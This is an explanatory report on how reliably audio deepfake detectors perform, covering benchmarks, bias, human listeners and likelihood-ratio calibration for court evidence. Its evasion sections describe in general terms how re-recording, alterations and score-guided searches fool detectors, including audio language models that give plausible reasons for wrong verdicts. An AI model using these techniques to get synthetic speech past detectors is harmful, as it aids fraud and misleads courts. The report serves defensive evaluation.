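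A threshold's false-alarm rate can also change on new recordings, and it is hard to predict whether it will rise or fall. Zhou and Wang's detector rejected most of the genuine recordings in an unfamiliar collection. *Zero-Shot Temporal Localisation of Audio Deepfakes in Multi-Speaker Conversations* (2026) found that the rate can also fall. The researchers built a system that marks which seconds of a conversation are synthetic, and fixed its settings on an artificial benchmark, where it wrongly flagged 5.3 percent of genuine speech. They then ran it with the same settings on forty one-minute excerpts from real meetings, all of them genuine. It flagged 1.7 percent of the audio with one underlying detector and 0.4 percent with another, but 82.5 percent with a third, AASIST. Only a test on recordings like the user's own could have shown which of these rates to expect.

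### Why accuracy falls

King considers speech from generation methods that were absent from training to be the hardest problem for detectors, including methods whose speech isn't very good. A detector learns the traces that particular generators leave, and a new generator may leave different ones, however natural it sounds to people. In *Audio Language Model for Deepfake Detection Grounded in Acoustic Chain-of-Thought*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on the six training methods of ASVspoof 2019 and tested it on each of the thirteen others. It recognized all 63 test recordings from one method but only 14 of 64 from another. An average over the thirteen would not show this difference between methods, which matters because a forger needs only one method that evades the detector.

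Genuine speech varies too. In *Bona fide Cross Testing Reveals Weak Spot in Audio Deepfake Detection Systems*, Kwok, Yip and colleagues (2025) criticize reporting one equal error rate for a whole dataset, because clean, read speech usually dominates it. They paired more than 160 sets of synthetic speech with nine collections of genuine speech and calculated a separate rate for each pair. Berisha and colleagues reanalyzed the results of the study's best detector and found that its error rates were fairly low for generators released up to 2022 but rose sharply for those from 2024. They rose most for meetings, interviews and social media, and least for read speech. Each of these rates assumes a threshold set for that pair, so a user with one fixed threshold would do worse.

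Phone lines and compression remove some of the evidence that detectors use. A traditional phone call carries only frequencies between about 300 and 3,400 hertz, so a detector can't find traces of synthesis above that range. Compression also adds distortions that a detector may mistake for signs of synthesis. Background noise and echo cause similar problems. Short clips contain less speech to judge, which may be why some products refuse them.

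Speaking style may also affect how often detectors are wrong. *Too Emotional to Be Fake?* (2026) set thresholds on speech with a steady emotion and applied them to speech in which the emotion changes partway through. It describes these shifts as exposing failures in speech detectors. Such shifts may occur when a caller becomes frightened or a politician loses patience in a leaked recording.

Some detectors do well on a benchmark because they rely on a shortcut, a difference between genuine and synthetic recordings that exists only in that dataset. For example, if the genuine recordings have some room noise between words and the synthetic ones have perfect silence, a detector can tell them apart by the pauses. It will then fail on a synthetic recording with added room noise, and on a genuine one from software that mutes pauses. AASIST is vulnerable in this way because it depends on silence,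 as described earlier.

Testing a detector on a second dataset often fails to reveal shortcuts, because the two datasets may share sources. The audit by Staněk and colleagues covered 39 datasets and found that many take their genuine speech from the same few collections, mainly LJ Speech, VCTK, AISHELL and recordings from the audiobook project LibriVox. A detector that has learned to recognize one of these collections would also pass a test on another dataset that uses it. The Podonos clips have the same weakness, since their genuine speech comes from VCTK, LJ Speech and LibriTTS, which is itself derived from LibriVox. The auditors could not measure the exact overlap between datasets, because the documentation for many of them doesn't specify which recordings were used.

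Berisha and colleagues argue that developers can never collect enough data to cover every combination of these conditions. For example, 20 kinds of microphone, 10 kinds of room, 10 codecs and 50 generators would make 100,000 combinations, and each new generator would add another 2,000. They call the growing gap between these combinations and the available data "coverage debt".

The multiplication exaggerates the problem if what a detector learns about a codec with one generator carries over to other generators. Berisha and colleagues doubt that this works well, because the differences between genuine and synthetic speech vary from one condition to the next. But Selvarajan and colleagues report at least 99.69 percent accuracy for ARCAS in each of the 12 codec and telephone conditions in ASVspoof 5. So a detector can learn to handle many channels at once, at least on a benchmark its developers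 know. The multiplication argument is stronger for conditions nobody has recorded yet, such as speech from next year's generators.

### Languages and groups of speakers

Researchers disagree about how much an unfamiliar language reduces detectors' accuracy. *Where are we in audio deepfake detection?* (2024) found that detectors built on large speech models stayed accurate in other languages even though they were trained to detect fakes only in English. But *AUDDT* found that a widely used detector of this kind was far less accurate in languages it had not been trained on. The two studies tested different recordings, so neither establishes how well a detector would work in a particular language. The near-guessing results on ML-ITW don't isolate the effect of language, because that collection also differs from the training data in sound quality and speech generators.

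Most datasets don't help measure how often detectors are wrong on unfamiliar speech. In the audit by Staněk and colleagues, 25 of the 39 datasets contained only one language, usually English or Chinese, and only 19 gave the numbers of male and female speakers. Information about speakers' accent, age, ethnicity and disability was almost entirely missing, so nobody can use these datasets to check whether a detector makes more mistakes with, say, older speakers or people with a speech impairment.

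The available evidence suggests that detectors make more errors on some kinds of speech than on others. *DeepFense*, a toolkit for training and testing detectors, revealed what its developers call severe biases by speaker gender, language and audio quality, even in detectors with high overall accuracy. Staněk, Srna and colleagues (2025) built a dataset, *SCDF*, to measure such differences. It has over 237,000 recordings in five languages, balanced between men and women and covering a wide range of ages. But the recordings come from only 50 speakers, too few to say much about any particular accent or age group.

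A low overall false-alarm rate can hide a much higher rate for a small group. Suppose a bank's detector has a false-alarm rate of 1 percent for most customers but 20 percent for the 5 percent of customers who have a particular accent. The overall rate is 1.95 percent, which might look acceptable, but customers with that accent would make up more than half of those the bank wrongly rejected.

### Partial fakes

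Partial fakes remain difficult even for detectors trained on them. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* cites results for detectors trained on PartialSpoof, an early collection of partial fakes. On three newer collections, these detectors had equal error rates of 23.7, 24.5 and 51.4 percent. By comparison, Selvarajan and colleagues report that ARCAS recognized 99.60 percent of 4.8 million fully synthetic recordings from five public benchmarks.

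The system that marks synthetic seconds in a conversation has a false-alarm rate of 1.7 percent of the time, so it would mark about a minute of genuine speech as synthetic in a one-hour recording. A forger may have changed only one or two seconds. The same study found that short inserted segments from an unfamiliar generator were still hard to locate, and left that problem to future work. A clean result therefore gives little assurance that the recording is unaltered.

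### How well ordinary listeners do

The most quoted figure for human accuracy is 55.5 percent, from a 2024 review by Diel and colleagues of 56 studies with 86,155 participants. That average covers images, video, text and audio. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) reports that the figure for audio alone was 62 percent.

Müller and Choong ran a listening test as an online game, in which 1,768 players made 35,532 judgments about genuine recordings and speech from 138 generators. Players missed 28.8 percent of the synthetic recordings and called 35.9 percent of the genuine ones synthetic. They had the most trouble with speech from commercial services, which they identified as synthetic only 61.3 percent of the time. With practice, overall accuracy rose from 67 percent in the first five rounds to 71 percent among people who had played more than fifteen.

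In a similar game in 2021, players called only 27.3 percent of genuine recordings synthetic. Müller and Choong conclude that people have become more suspicious of real speech. This is plausible, but the genuine recordings also changed. At least two of the three collections in the new game did not exist in 2021, and one of them was In-the-Wild, whose recordings are more varied than laboratory speech. Some players may have been reacting to poorer sound.

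Listeners' performance also depends heavily on the generator. Šalko and colleagues (2026) tested 82 untrained listeners on speech from YourTTS, an open-source system from 2022, and on ElevenLabs speech from 2024. Malinka and colleagues report the results as F1 scores, which combine the share of synthetic sentences that listeners caught with the share of their "synthetic" verdicts that were right, with 1 being perfect. Listeners scored 0.92 on YourTTS and 0.48 on ElevenLabs. When one sentence in four was synthetic, the scores were 0.90 and 0.29.

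A detector that ran alongside the online game was right 94.5 percent of the time, far more often than the players. But it had trained partly on public data, and the game's recordings came from public collections, so its training data may have included some of them. Even so, its accuracy fell to 83.7 percent on speech from generators that, like VALL-E, work by continuing a sample of speech. Good detectors clearly outperform untrained listeners on clean recordings, but a detector with an equal error rate near 50 percent on social media recordings has no such advantage there.

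General-purpose AI models are not a good substitute for specialized detectors. *SEAR* (Wan, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested six audio models, including smaller ones from Google and OpenAI, on the 2019 and 2021 ASVspoof data. The best average F1 score on any part of the data was 0.52, on benchmarks where specialized detectors make few errors. The models explained their verdicts fluently, but did no better than chance when asked to pick, from four options, the feature of the sound that most strongly suggested synthesis.

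### Whether retraining closes the gap

Developers reply that many of these failures come from old training data, and there is good evidence for this. One detector tested by Chen and colleagues correctly classified 98.7 percent of ASVspoof 2019 recordings but only 47.4 percent of a newer set, whose synthetic speech came from two recent generators. After they added examples of the newer material to the training data, the detector's accuracy rose to 95.1 percent on the newer set and fell to 95.7 percent on ASVspoof 2019. In the Podonos results, the leading system's error rate fell from 1.95 percent in May to 0.07 percent in October.

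In both results, developers had time to adapt their detectors to the generators being tested. Chen and colleagues tested the retrained detector only on new recordings from the same two generators. The Podonos clips have stayed the same since May, so by October vendors had had at least five months to collect speech from the generators that produced them. The improvement doesn't show how the detectors would have done against a generator released in October. A fair test would use only generators released after the developers had finished training, and would report how long each detector took to recover.

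Newer training data is not always enough. The June edition of Podonos' *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* added open detectors trained on ASVspoof 5 and found them no better than those trained on the 2019 data. *DeepFense* found that the choice of training dataset made a large difference. Detectors trained on one collection did well on unfamiliar speech, while those trained on another failed almost completely.

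Larger speech models have also helped, though size alone explains little. In *Post-training for Deepfake Speech Detection*, Ge, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave large speech models extra training on genuine and artificially distorted speech in many languages, and reported strong results on unseen synthetic speech. Yet when Podonos tested a version of their AntiDeepfake detector with about two billion parameters, it missed more than half of the synthetic clips at its default threshold. A version of ARCAS with about 90 million parameters made only three errors, the same number as the 290-million version. Vendors don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't tell how much of the difference comes from better methods and how much from training on examples from the generators used in the test. *Teffic-Audio* (2026), which describes a detector meant for varied conditions, acknowledges that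 evidence is still limited on how to build one that works everywhere.

Berisha and colleagues also claim that no amount of data can bring the error rate to zero, because as synthesis improves and phone lines degrade both kinds of speech, some synthetic recordings will become indistinguishable from genuine ones. That must be true of some recordings, such as a very short word on a very bad line. But it doesn't establish how high the minimum error rate is, and three errors in 4,524 clips suggest that it is still very low for clean, read English. The telephone versions of the Podonos clips would show how much higher it is on a phone line, because the words, speakers and generators are the same.

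## How well do detectors withstand deliberate evasion?

Most detectors withstand deliberate evasion poorly. In published tests, simple alterations made some of the best commercial detectors reject most of the genuine recordings tested. Retraining on altered speech recovers much of the lost accuracy, but rarely all of it.

### Why an average error rate says little about an attacker

Developers usually measure error rates on recordings whose makers weren't trying to fool the detector, but a forger looks for recordings that the detector misses. Suppose a detector misses 1 percent of synthetic recordings, and a forger makes 100 versions of one fake. If the errors were independent, the chance that at least one version would pass would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. Versions of the same recording tend to get similar scores, so the real chance may be lower. But a forger who sees the scores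 can use them to guide later versions and succeed more often than by varying the fake at random.

Access to the detector therefore matters as much as its miss rate. A forger with a private copy can test different versions of a fake voice and use only one that passes. Without a copy, the forger has to try them on the bank itself, which would probably notice dozens of rejected calls.

Some attackers want a detector to miss synthetic speech, while others want it to raise a false alarm on a genuine recording that embarrasses or incriminates them. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron used the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit of dismissing real evidence as fake. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* concluded that listeners have become more suspicious of genuine recordings. If so, the public may be increasingly ready to believe claims that real recordings are fake. But attackers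 can alter only the copies they control, so if somebody has kept the original file, an examiner can test that instead.

### Altered and re-recorded speech

Attackers can add noise to a recording or put it through ordinary processing, such as compression or re-recording, without knowing anything about the detector. They can also use software to search for changes that mislead a particular detector, which usually requires access to that detector or a similar one.

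For *Replay Attacks Against Audio Deepfake Detection* (2025), Müller, Kawa and colleagues played genuine and synthetic speech through loudspeakers and recorded it again, using 109 combinations of loudspeaker and microphone. The best detector's equal error rate rose from 4.7 to 18.2 percent. It still recognized about 98 percent of the genuine recordings, but the share of fakes it caught fell from 82–100 percent to 41–66 percent, depending on the generator. Adding noise to the original files made little difference, so re-recording probably removed traces of synthesis that the detector relied on.

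Commercial detectors have similar weaknesses. Müller, Kawa and colleagues (2025), in *DeePen*, applied 17 kinds of alteration to genuine and synthetic recordings without knowing how the detectors worked. The two best commercial products recognized every unaltered genuine recording. After the most effective alteration, they recognized only 14 and 25 percent of the genuine recordings from ASVspoof 2019. After a different alteration, one of the two products caught only 13 percent of the fakes in a newer collection. Both products resisted most of the 17 alterations, so their average results would have looked fairly good.

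Resemble AI has automated this kind of test for its own detector. *Proteus* (Müller, Bukkapatnam and Ahmed, 2026) describes a program that tries sequences of alterations with access only to the detector's scores. It discards any result in which the words or the voice are no longer recognizable. From eight source recordings, half of them genuine, it produced 4,847 usable results. The 100 results with the largest score changes were all genuine speech that the detector rated as more synthetic after alteration. Eight recordings are too few to estimate an error rate, but they suggest that a detector can be hard to fool with fakes and still be easily made to mistake real recordings for fakes.

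Whether altering a recording makes a detector flag genuine speech or miss fakes probably depends on what the detector learned about poor sound. If the fakes in its training data sounded worse than the genuine recordings, it may treat any damage as a sign of synthesis. In the re-recording study, detectors trained on some older collections labelled both genuine and fake re-recordings as synthetic. A detector without this bias is more likely to miss fakes, because the damage hides the traces of synthesis it relies on.

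Some speech generators add an inaudible watermark to everything they produce, and these watermarks can also cause false alarms. When Müller and Debus (2026), in *The Watermark Shortcut*, added one to 100 genuine recordings, a commercial detector's false-alarm rate rose from 4 to 13 percent. The vendor confirmed that many of the fakes in its training data carried the same watermark. The detector had learned to treat the watermark as evidence of synthesis, although it still caught nearly all fakes without one.

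### Changes optimized against a detector

An attacker with a complete copy of a detector can calculate which small changes to a recording will move the detector's score the most. *Adversarial Attacks on Audio Deepfake Detection* (Uddin, Farooq and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve research detectors against four methods of this kind and four simpler alterations. Even on unaltered recordings, average equal error rates were high, at 30 percent for the six detectors that analyzed the sound directly and 19 percent for the six that analyzed spectrograms.

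The simpler alterations raised these average error rates to between 42 and 53 percent, which is close to guessing, though some alterations were drastic enough for a listener to notice. Two of the optimized methods raised the averages above 60 percent, which is worse than guessing, and one raised the average to 87 percent for the detectors that analyzed sound directly. These are worst cases, because commercial vendors don't normally give customers a complete copy of the detector.

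Attackers without a copy of the target detector can optimize a fake against a different one and hope it also fools the target. In the ASVspoof 5 competition, the people who made the fakes could tune them against stand-in detectors but never saw the competitors' systems (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, *ASVspoof 5*, 2024). Seven of the 16 attacks in the final test also used filters optimized to mislead detectors, speaker-verification software or both.

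A later paper, *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026), reports the results for 53 teams. It ranks them by a weighted error, the miss rate plus 1.9 times the false-alarm rate, at whichever threshold gives the lowest total. The organizers chose this weight by assuming that 5 percent of recordings are fake and that a miss does ten times as much harm as a false alarm (0.95 ÷ 0.05 ÷ 10 = 1.9). Among teams that could train only on the competition's own data, the filter aimed at detectors raised the typical weighted error substantially.

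Teams that could use large pretrained speech models did much better, and for them the optimized attacks were only somewhat harder than the others. The hardest attack for these teams was unoptimized speech from YourTTS, a 2022 generator. Their cost on it was 0.33, equivalent to both error rates being about 11 percent. A newer detector, described in *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026), shows the same pattern. Its equal error rate is 3.6 percent on the whole test, 5.0 percent on one of the optimized attacks and 7.7 percent on YourTTS.

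The speaker-verification system in *Integrated Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification via a Three-Class Formulation and LLR* (2026) did less well, and six of the seven optimized attacks were among those that confused it most. Other research also suggests that attacks made for one detector often work against others, but not reliably. *FoeGlass* (2026) found that fakes chosen to defeat one detector usually fooled others more often than ordinary fakes did. The detector-fooling filter introduced in *Malafide* (2023) carried over to one detector but failed against another.

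The ASVspoof 5 attacks were also finalized before the newer detectors existed, so an attacker who could query one of those detectors would probably evade it more often than these results suggest.

### Detectors that explain their verdicts

A detector that gave reasons would be easier to question in court. Audio language models, which take in sound and produce text, can give them. In *SARA*, Nguyen, Fleming and Le (2026) trained five of these models to comment on features such as rhythm, breathing and hesitation before deciding whether a recording was fake. The models correctly classified about 96 to 98 percent of unaltered recordings from ASVspoof 2019.

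The researchers then altered the sound in preset ways that required no knowledge of the models. On average, 47 percent of these attacks succeeded when the models gave reasons for their verdicts, compared with 34 percent when they gave only a verdict. The reasons also supported the verdict less often after these changes, by 14 percentage points, so a careful reader might notice the conflict and suspect that something was wrong.

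Changing the wording of the synthetic speech was more effective and harder to notice. These attacks succeeded 62 percent of the time, and the model's stated reasons remained almost as consistent with its verdicts as before. When the verdict was wrong, only about 18 percent of the reasons contradicted it, so most wrong verdicts came with a plausible explanation.

The explanations may not describe the recording accurately either. Even the best model correctly answered only 49 percent of questions about a recording's features. A program trained to recognize attacks from inconsistencies in the explanations achieved an F1 score of 0.78, but only 0.54 on explanations from models trained on a different set of examples. An expert who presents such an explanation to a jury should therefore have test results for the model's explanations as well as its verdicts.

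### How much defenses help

The most common defense is to add altered recordings to the detector's training data. In *DeePen*, retraining an open detector on all 17 alterations raised its average accuracy from 82.0 to 94.9 percent, but it was still wrong about a fifth of the time on the hardest alteration. Training on just nine of the alterations worked almost as well, so some of the protection extended to alterations the detector had not trained on.

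Other results are less encouraging. Retraining only reduced the equal error rate on re-recorded speech from 18.2 to 11.0 percent, even though the researchers had used acoustic measurements from the same loudspeakers, rooms and microphones as in the test. A real attacker would probably use different equipment. Uddin and colleagues retrained their four best detectors on both simple and optimized attacks. Under attack, the two that analyzed sound then had an average equal error rate of 28 percent, and the two that used spectrograms averaged 18 percent. Both rates were slightly higher than without an attack.

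Retraining works best when developers know exactly what is misleading the detector. In a laboratory version of the watermark experiment, a detector trained only on watermarked fakes misclassified 58 percent of watermarked genuine recordings as synthetic. Müller and Debus then trained it on genuine and synthetic speech, each with and without the watermark. After that, adding the watermark changed the false-alarm rate by less than one percentage point.

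A harder test is to let the attacker adapt to the retrained detector. Resemble AI repeats its search for weaknesses after each retraining, to confirm that the old ones are gone and to find new ones. However, the company's paper gives no figures for how much harder the detector becomes to fool.

Developers can also combine detectors, so that an attacker has to fool several at once. The leading ASVspoof 5 teams combined between two and ten detectors, though the competition did not measure how much this improved resistance to attack. Combining detectors helps less if they share weaknesses, and Wang and colleagues warn that the best systems are becoming more similar in design.

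Frequent detector updates shorten the useful life of any attack, but each update can change the scores, the best threshold and the calibration, so error rates measured on the old version may not apply to the new one. Rerunning the software on a stored set of test recordings is quick. Retesting any human judgment involved takes longer, and testers must also add examples of new attacks to the recordings as they appear.

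A bank has to decide during the call, so it will usually want the newest detector version it has been able to test. A forensic laboratory can use one version for several months and validate it thoroughly. It should also keep a copy of every version it has used in a case, so that the other side can repeat the analysis. The laboratory can re-examine an old recording with a newer detector, so a forger who wants to deceive a court also has to fool detectors developed after the forgery was made.

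### Disguise and mimicry in the voiceprint era

Voiceprint examiners also faced people who wanted to mislead them. Oscar Tosi left disguised voices out of his large study, but other researchers tested them. Endres, Bambach and Flösser (1971), in *Voice Spectrograms as a Function of Age, Voice Disguise, and Voice Imitation*, found that speakers could greatly change their formants by disguising their voices. Imitators of well-known people could also change their formants and pitch, but could not match those of the people they imitated.

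In *Effects of Selected Vocal Disguises upon Spectrographic Speaker Identification* (1976), Reich, Moll and Curtis measured how vocal disguise affected examiners' accuracy. Examiners matched undisguised voices correctly about 57 percent of the time, but accuracy fell to about 22 percent when speakers chose their own disguise. Disguising a voice, like re-recording a fake, required no technical knowledge and no access to the examiner.

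A criminal could therefore avoid a match fairly easily but would have had trouble producing someone else's voiceprint, which gave innocent people some protection. Detectors offer no such protection, since simple alterations have caused both misses and false alarms. Attackers can also practice more, because a program can test thousands of altered recordings on a detector and keep the best, which a criminal in 1970 could not do with a human examiner.

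### Secrecy and disclosure

Vendors have good reason to keep their detectors secret. The most damaging attacks in the research used a complete copy of the detector, but Resemble AI's automated search needed only a stream of scores. A vendor can make such searches harder by limiting the number of queries or by returning a verdict without a score. Researchers hold back some details too. *Proteus* omits the settings of its most effective alterations. *ASVspoof 5* (2026) shares its resources with other researchers, except for the tools and protocols for making the fakes.

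But keeping a detector's design secret gives limited protection. The testers in *DeePen* knew nothing about the commercial detectors and still defeated them with simple alterations. Attacks developed against a public detector can also work against a private one.

Secrecy also makes a result harder to challenge. In the watermark experiment, outsiders could measure the extra false alarms, but only the vendor could confirm that the training data had caused them. Someone whose genuine recording was rejected for this reason would have had little chance of discovering it from a score. Anyone challenging a result needs to run the same version of the detector on other recordings, including altered copies of the disputed one, and to know what kinds of speech the detector was trained on.

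Nguyen and colleagues argue for "defensive disclosure", publishing detectors' weaknesses so that developers can fix them before attackers exploit them, but acknowledge that the same information could help forgers. The argument is strongest when a fix is available. If retraining recovers only part of the lost accuracy, as with re-recorded speech, publishing the exact method may help attackers for longer than it helps defenders. Researchers can reduce this risk by telling vendors first and publishing error rates without the settings that produced them.

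Supervised access is a reasonable compromise for disputes. An independent laboratory would hold the exact version of the detector used in the case, and experts for both sides could test it there under a confidentiality order. They would see the scores and validation records but could not take the software away. The laboratory would log every query to make leaks easier to trace. Courts already use similar orders to let experts inspect trade secrets.

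This arrangement costs money, and many defendants in voiceprint cases had no expert at all, so a defendant who can't afford one would need public funding. A strict limit on queries would also prevent the kind of search that reveals a detector's worst failures. The court should therefore set the limit, not the vendor. The experts could report in open court the error rates for each general kind of alteration and keep the working details sealed. If a vendor refuses even supervised testing, the court has no good way to check whether the detector would withstand an attack, and should not assume that it would.

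## What does a detector's score prove about one recording?

A detector's score proves little about a recording on its own. It becomes evidence once somebody has measured how often synthetic and genuine recordings like the disputed one receive that score. The ratio of those two frequencies is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the score supports the recording being synthetic rather than genuine. A court can weigh that ratio alongside everything else it knows about the recording.

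### Why "86% fake" is not an 86 percent probability

Many detectors report their score as a percentage. *86% fake* (Zotovic, Pusey and Ramkissoon, 2026), an article for lawyers, gives the example of a tool that rates a video as 86 percent likely to be a deepfake without checking whether compression or editing could explain the result.

The percentage usually comes from the last step of a neural network, which converts its output to a number between 0 and 1. That step doesn't guarantee that 86 percent of recordings scored at 86 percent are synthetic. The detector that ranked first among ASVspoof 5 entries using large pretrained speech models produced scores between 0 and 1, but the organizers needed log-likelihood ratios, which can take any value. When Wang and colleagues treated the scores as such ratios and set thresholds in advance, many of those thresholds made the detector accept or reject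 every recording. The detector had sorted the recordings well, even though its scores could not be taken literally, and replacing each score p with log(p/(1 − p)) greatly improved the decisions.

Even a percentage that matched the frequencies in a test would depend on the mix of recordings in that test. The ASVspoof 5 training data has 163,560 synthetic recordings and 18,797 genuine ones, or 8.7 to 1. Suppose a detector matched the frequencies in this collection perfectly and gave a recording an 86 percent chance of being synthetic. Those odds, about 6 to 1, are lower than the 8.7 to 1 for a recording picked at random from the collection. The score would therefore be slight evidence that the recording was genuine, with a likelihood ratio of about 0.7. Developers often correct for such an imbalance, but a user who sees only "86%" can't tell whether they did.

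The percentage also leaves out the circumstances of the case. A detector gives the same sound the same score whether the file came from a police recorder or was posted by an anonymous account just before an election.

### Turning the score into a likelihood ratio

As in forensic voice comparison, an examiner can compare how probable the evidence is under two hypotheses. For the origin question, they are that a machine produced the speech and that a human did:

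LR = P(score | synthetic) ÷ P(score | genuine)

Suppose the prosecution offers a voice message as evidence and the defendant says it is fake. A detector gives it a score of 0.86. The laboratory runs the same detector on 400 synthetic and 400 genuine recordings and counts how many score between 0.84 and 0.88. It finds 60 synthetic recordings (15 percent) and 6 genuine ones (1.5 percent), so the likelihood ratio is 10. If the other evidence puts the odds of a fake at 1 to 4 (a 20 percent probability), the score raises them to 2.5 to 1 (about 71 percent).

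But those test recordings were clean, whereas the disputed message had gone through a messaging app and then been re-recorded on a second phone. The laboratory puts its 800 recordings through the same steps and runs the detector again. This time, 30 synthetic and 24 genuine recordings fall in the band.

| Test recordings | Synthetic in the band | Genuine in the band | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a fake |
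|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 60 of 400 | 6 of 400 | 10 | 71% |
| Processed like the disputed message | 30 of 400 | 24 of 400 | 1.25 | 24% |

The disputed message has the same score in both rows, but only the bottom row applies to it. In that row, the score hardly changes the initial 20 percent.

Both ratios are estimates from small counts. With only six genuine recordings in the band, the first ratio could plausibly be between 4 and 23, which would put the probability of a fake between 52 and 85 percent. The second could be between 0.7 and 2.1, so the test doesn't show which hypothesis the score supports.

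A wider band would contain more recordings, but their scores would be less like the one in the case. Examiners can avoid this problem by fitting curves to all the scores. Negroni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores*, tried a method that assumes two bell curves of equal width, one for synthetic recordings and one for genuine ones. If the curves have means m₁ and m₂ and standard deviation σ, then

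ln LR = (m₁ − m₂)/σ² × (score − (m₁ + m₂)/2)

With means of 6 and 2 and a standard deviation of 2, a score of 4 gives a ratio of 1, and each further point multiplies the ratio by about 2.7. A score of 20 therefore gives a ratio of nearly nine million, which no test on a few hundred recordings could support. An examiner should not report ratios far larger than the test recordings can justify.

Negroni and colleagues leave the prior odds to the court, along with the decision about how much each kind of error matters.

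### Which fakes belong in the test

The synthetic half of the test requires an examiner to work out which generator a forger might have used. This is much harder than working out who might have been speaking, which an examiner doing voice comparison can usually do from the recording.

In the clean test above, suppose four generators each produced 100 of the 400 synthetic recordings. An old generator produced 51 of the 60 synthetic recordings in the band, and three newer ones produced 3 each. The ratio of 10 is right only if the forger was equally likely to have used any of the four. If the old generator can't produce speech in the message's language, the ratio falls to 2, because 3 percent of the remaining synthetic recordings and 1.5 percent of the genuine ones are in the band. A report should therefore give results for each generator as well as the average.

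A forger may also have run many versions through a detector and kept one that passed. If the institution uses the same detector, a low score is weak evidence that the recording is genuine, because a fake selected this way would also score low. Tests on ordinary recordings can't measure this problem, since nobody selected those recordings to get past the detector.

### Research on calibrating detectors

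Researchers have begun to adapt calibration methods from speaker recognition. Cuccovillo, Aichroth and Köllmer (2024), in *Calibrating neural networks for synthetic speech detection*, describe a way to convert a detector's scores into likelihood ratios with little test data and no retraining. The method assumes that the detector always gives the same output for the same recording and was trained until it stopped improving. In their test on one detector, the method worked and also made the detector more tolerant of unsuitable recordings.

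A small amount of calibration data is enough only if the recordings are suitable. Negroni and colleagues tried four sets of calibration recordings, using between 10 and 1,000 fakes from each generator, and the number of recordings made almost no difference. Only the set that pooled fakes from several generators in the same dataset series as the test gave a log-likelihood-ratio cost (Cllr) below 1. At a Cllr of 1, the likelihood ratios are no more useful than ignoring the recordings.

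Zhou and Wang tested a way to recalibrate a detector on new recordings of unknown origin. It treats the most genuine-looking quarter of a collection as genuine and the most synthetic-looking quarter as synthetic. On the In-the-Wild collection, it cut the average of the false-alarm and miss rates from 39.5 to 24.4 percent. On another collection, 96 percent of which was synthetic, it made the detector accept every fake. The method works only when the mix of genuine and synthetic recordings is roughly what it assumes, and in a dispute that mix is unknown.

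Another approach is to build the detector around one person, such as a politician whom forgers are likely to imitate. *Calibrating POI-based Synthetic Speech Detection* (Le Roux, Cuccovillo and Aichroth, 2025) describes such a detector, which calibrates itself using statistics from the recording, and reports that it works well across several datasets. This could help with unfamiliar generators, because the detector relies on characteristics of the real speaker. A court would still need tests on recordings of known origin to know whether the self-calibration worked under the conditions of the case.

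### What two voice examiners could and could not detect

Without a calibrated detector, a court might ask a voice examiner to decide whether a recording is synthetic. Malinka and colleagues ran a rare test of how practicing examiners do this. They used 45 English recordings of nine public figures and 20 Czech recordings of four. Each recording contained four sentences and was genuine, completely synthetic, or genuine except for one synthetic sentence. The fakes came from the 2022 system YourTTS and a 2024 version of ElevenLabs, each working from about three minutes of the person's speech.

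Two Czech examiners first judged each sentence by ear, without their usual tools or any reference recordings. The table shows how many of the synthetic sentences they recognized between them.

| Synthetic sentences in | YourTTS | ElevenLabs |
|---|---|---|
| English, complete clones | 94% (68 of 72) | 65% (47 of 72) |
| Czech, complete clones | 84% (27 of 32) | 63% (20 of 32) |
| English, partial fakes | 94% (17 of 18) | 39% (7 of 18) |
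| Czech, partial fakes | 100% (8 of 8) | 63% (5 of 8) |

For complete clones, the examiners did worse on ElevenLabs clones in both languages, so working in a second language can't be the whole explanation. The averages also hide the opposite errors described earlier. One examiner missed most of the Czech ElevenLabs clones, and the other called most genuine sentences synthetic. They made the same kinds of errors on partial fakes. In the Czech ones from ElevenLabs, the first examiner missed 3 of the 4 synthetic sentences, while the second caught all 4 but also called 7 of the 12 genuine sentences around them synthetic.

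The examiners clearly outperformed untrained listeners only on complete ElevenLabs clones, where their F1 score in English was 0.79 and the listeners' was 0.48. They did worse than the listeners on YourTTS partial fakes, scoring 0.68 against 0.90.

In the second part, the first examiner compared all twenty Czech recordings with genuine speech from the same people, using the usual software, acoustic measurements and careful listening. The software's likelihood ratios addressed only whether the voices belonged to the same person, but the researchers had also asked the examiner to consider whether the recordings were synthetic.

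| Recordings (four of each) | Likelihood ratios for "same speaker" | Flagged as possibly synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 3.1 to 388 | 0 |
| Complete clones, YourTTS | 0.00000009 to 0.97 | 4 |
| Complete clones, ElevenLabs | 0.002, 4.6, 14.9 and 32.7 | 2 |
| Partial fakes, YourTTS | One was 215 | 4 |
| Partial fakes, ElevenLabs | 6.6 to 85.7 | 1 |

The two complete clones that the examiner did not flag had ratios of 14.9 and 32.7. The second had an average pitch of 114 hertz, compared with 88 in the reference recording, but the examiner did not treat the difference as a sign of synthesis. Close listening did help with the partial fake that had a ratio of 215. The examiner noticed something odd between 13 and 17 seconds and flagged the recording despite the strong match.

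A strong voice match can make a clone more likely. Suppose a court starts with odds of 10 to 10 to 1 that the speaker was the suspect, another person or a clone of the suspect. The examiner reports a likelihood ratio of 30, meaning the result is 30 times as likely if the speaker was the suspect as if it was another person. If good clones produce this result as often as the suspect's real voice does, the odds become 300 to 10 to 30. The probability that it was another person falls from about 48 to 3 percent, but the probability of a clone rises from about 5 to 9 percent, and the suspect is still only ten times as likely as a clone.

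The study had two examiners and twenty casework recordings, too few to show how often examiners miss clones in real cases. Knowing that some recordings were fake probably also led to more being flagged than in routine work. Newer generators may be harder to detect than the commercial one in the study, which dated from 2024.

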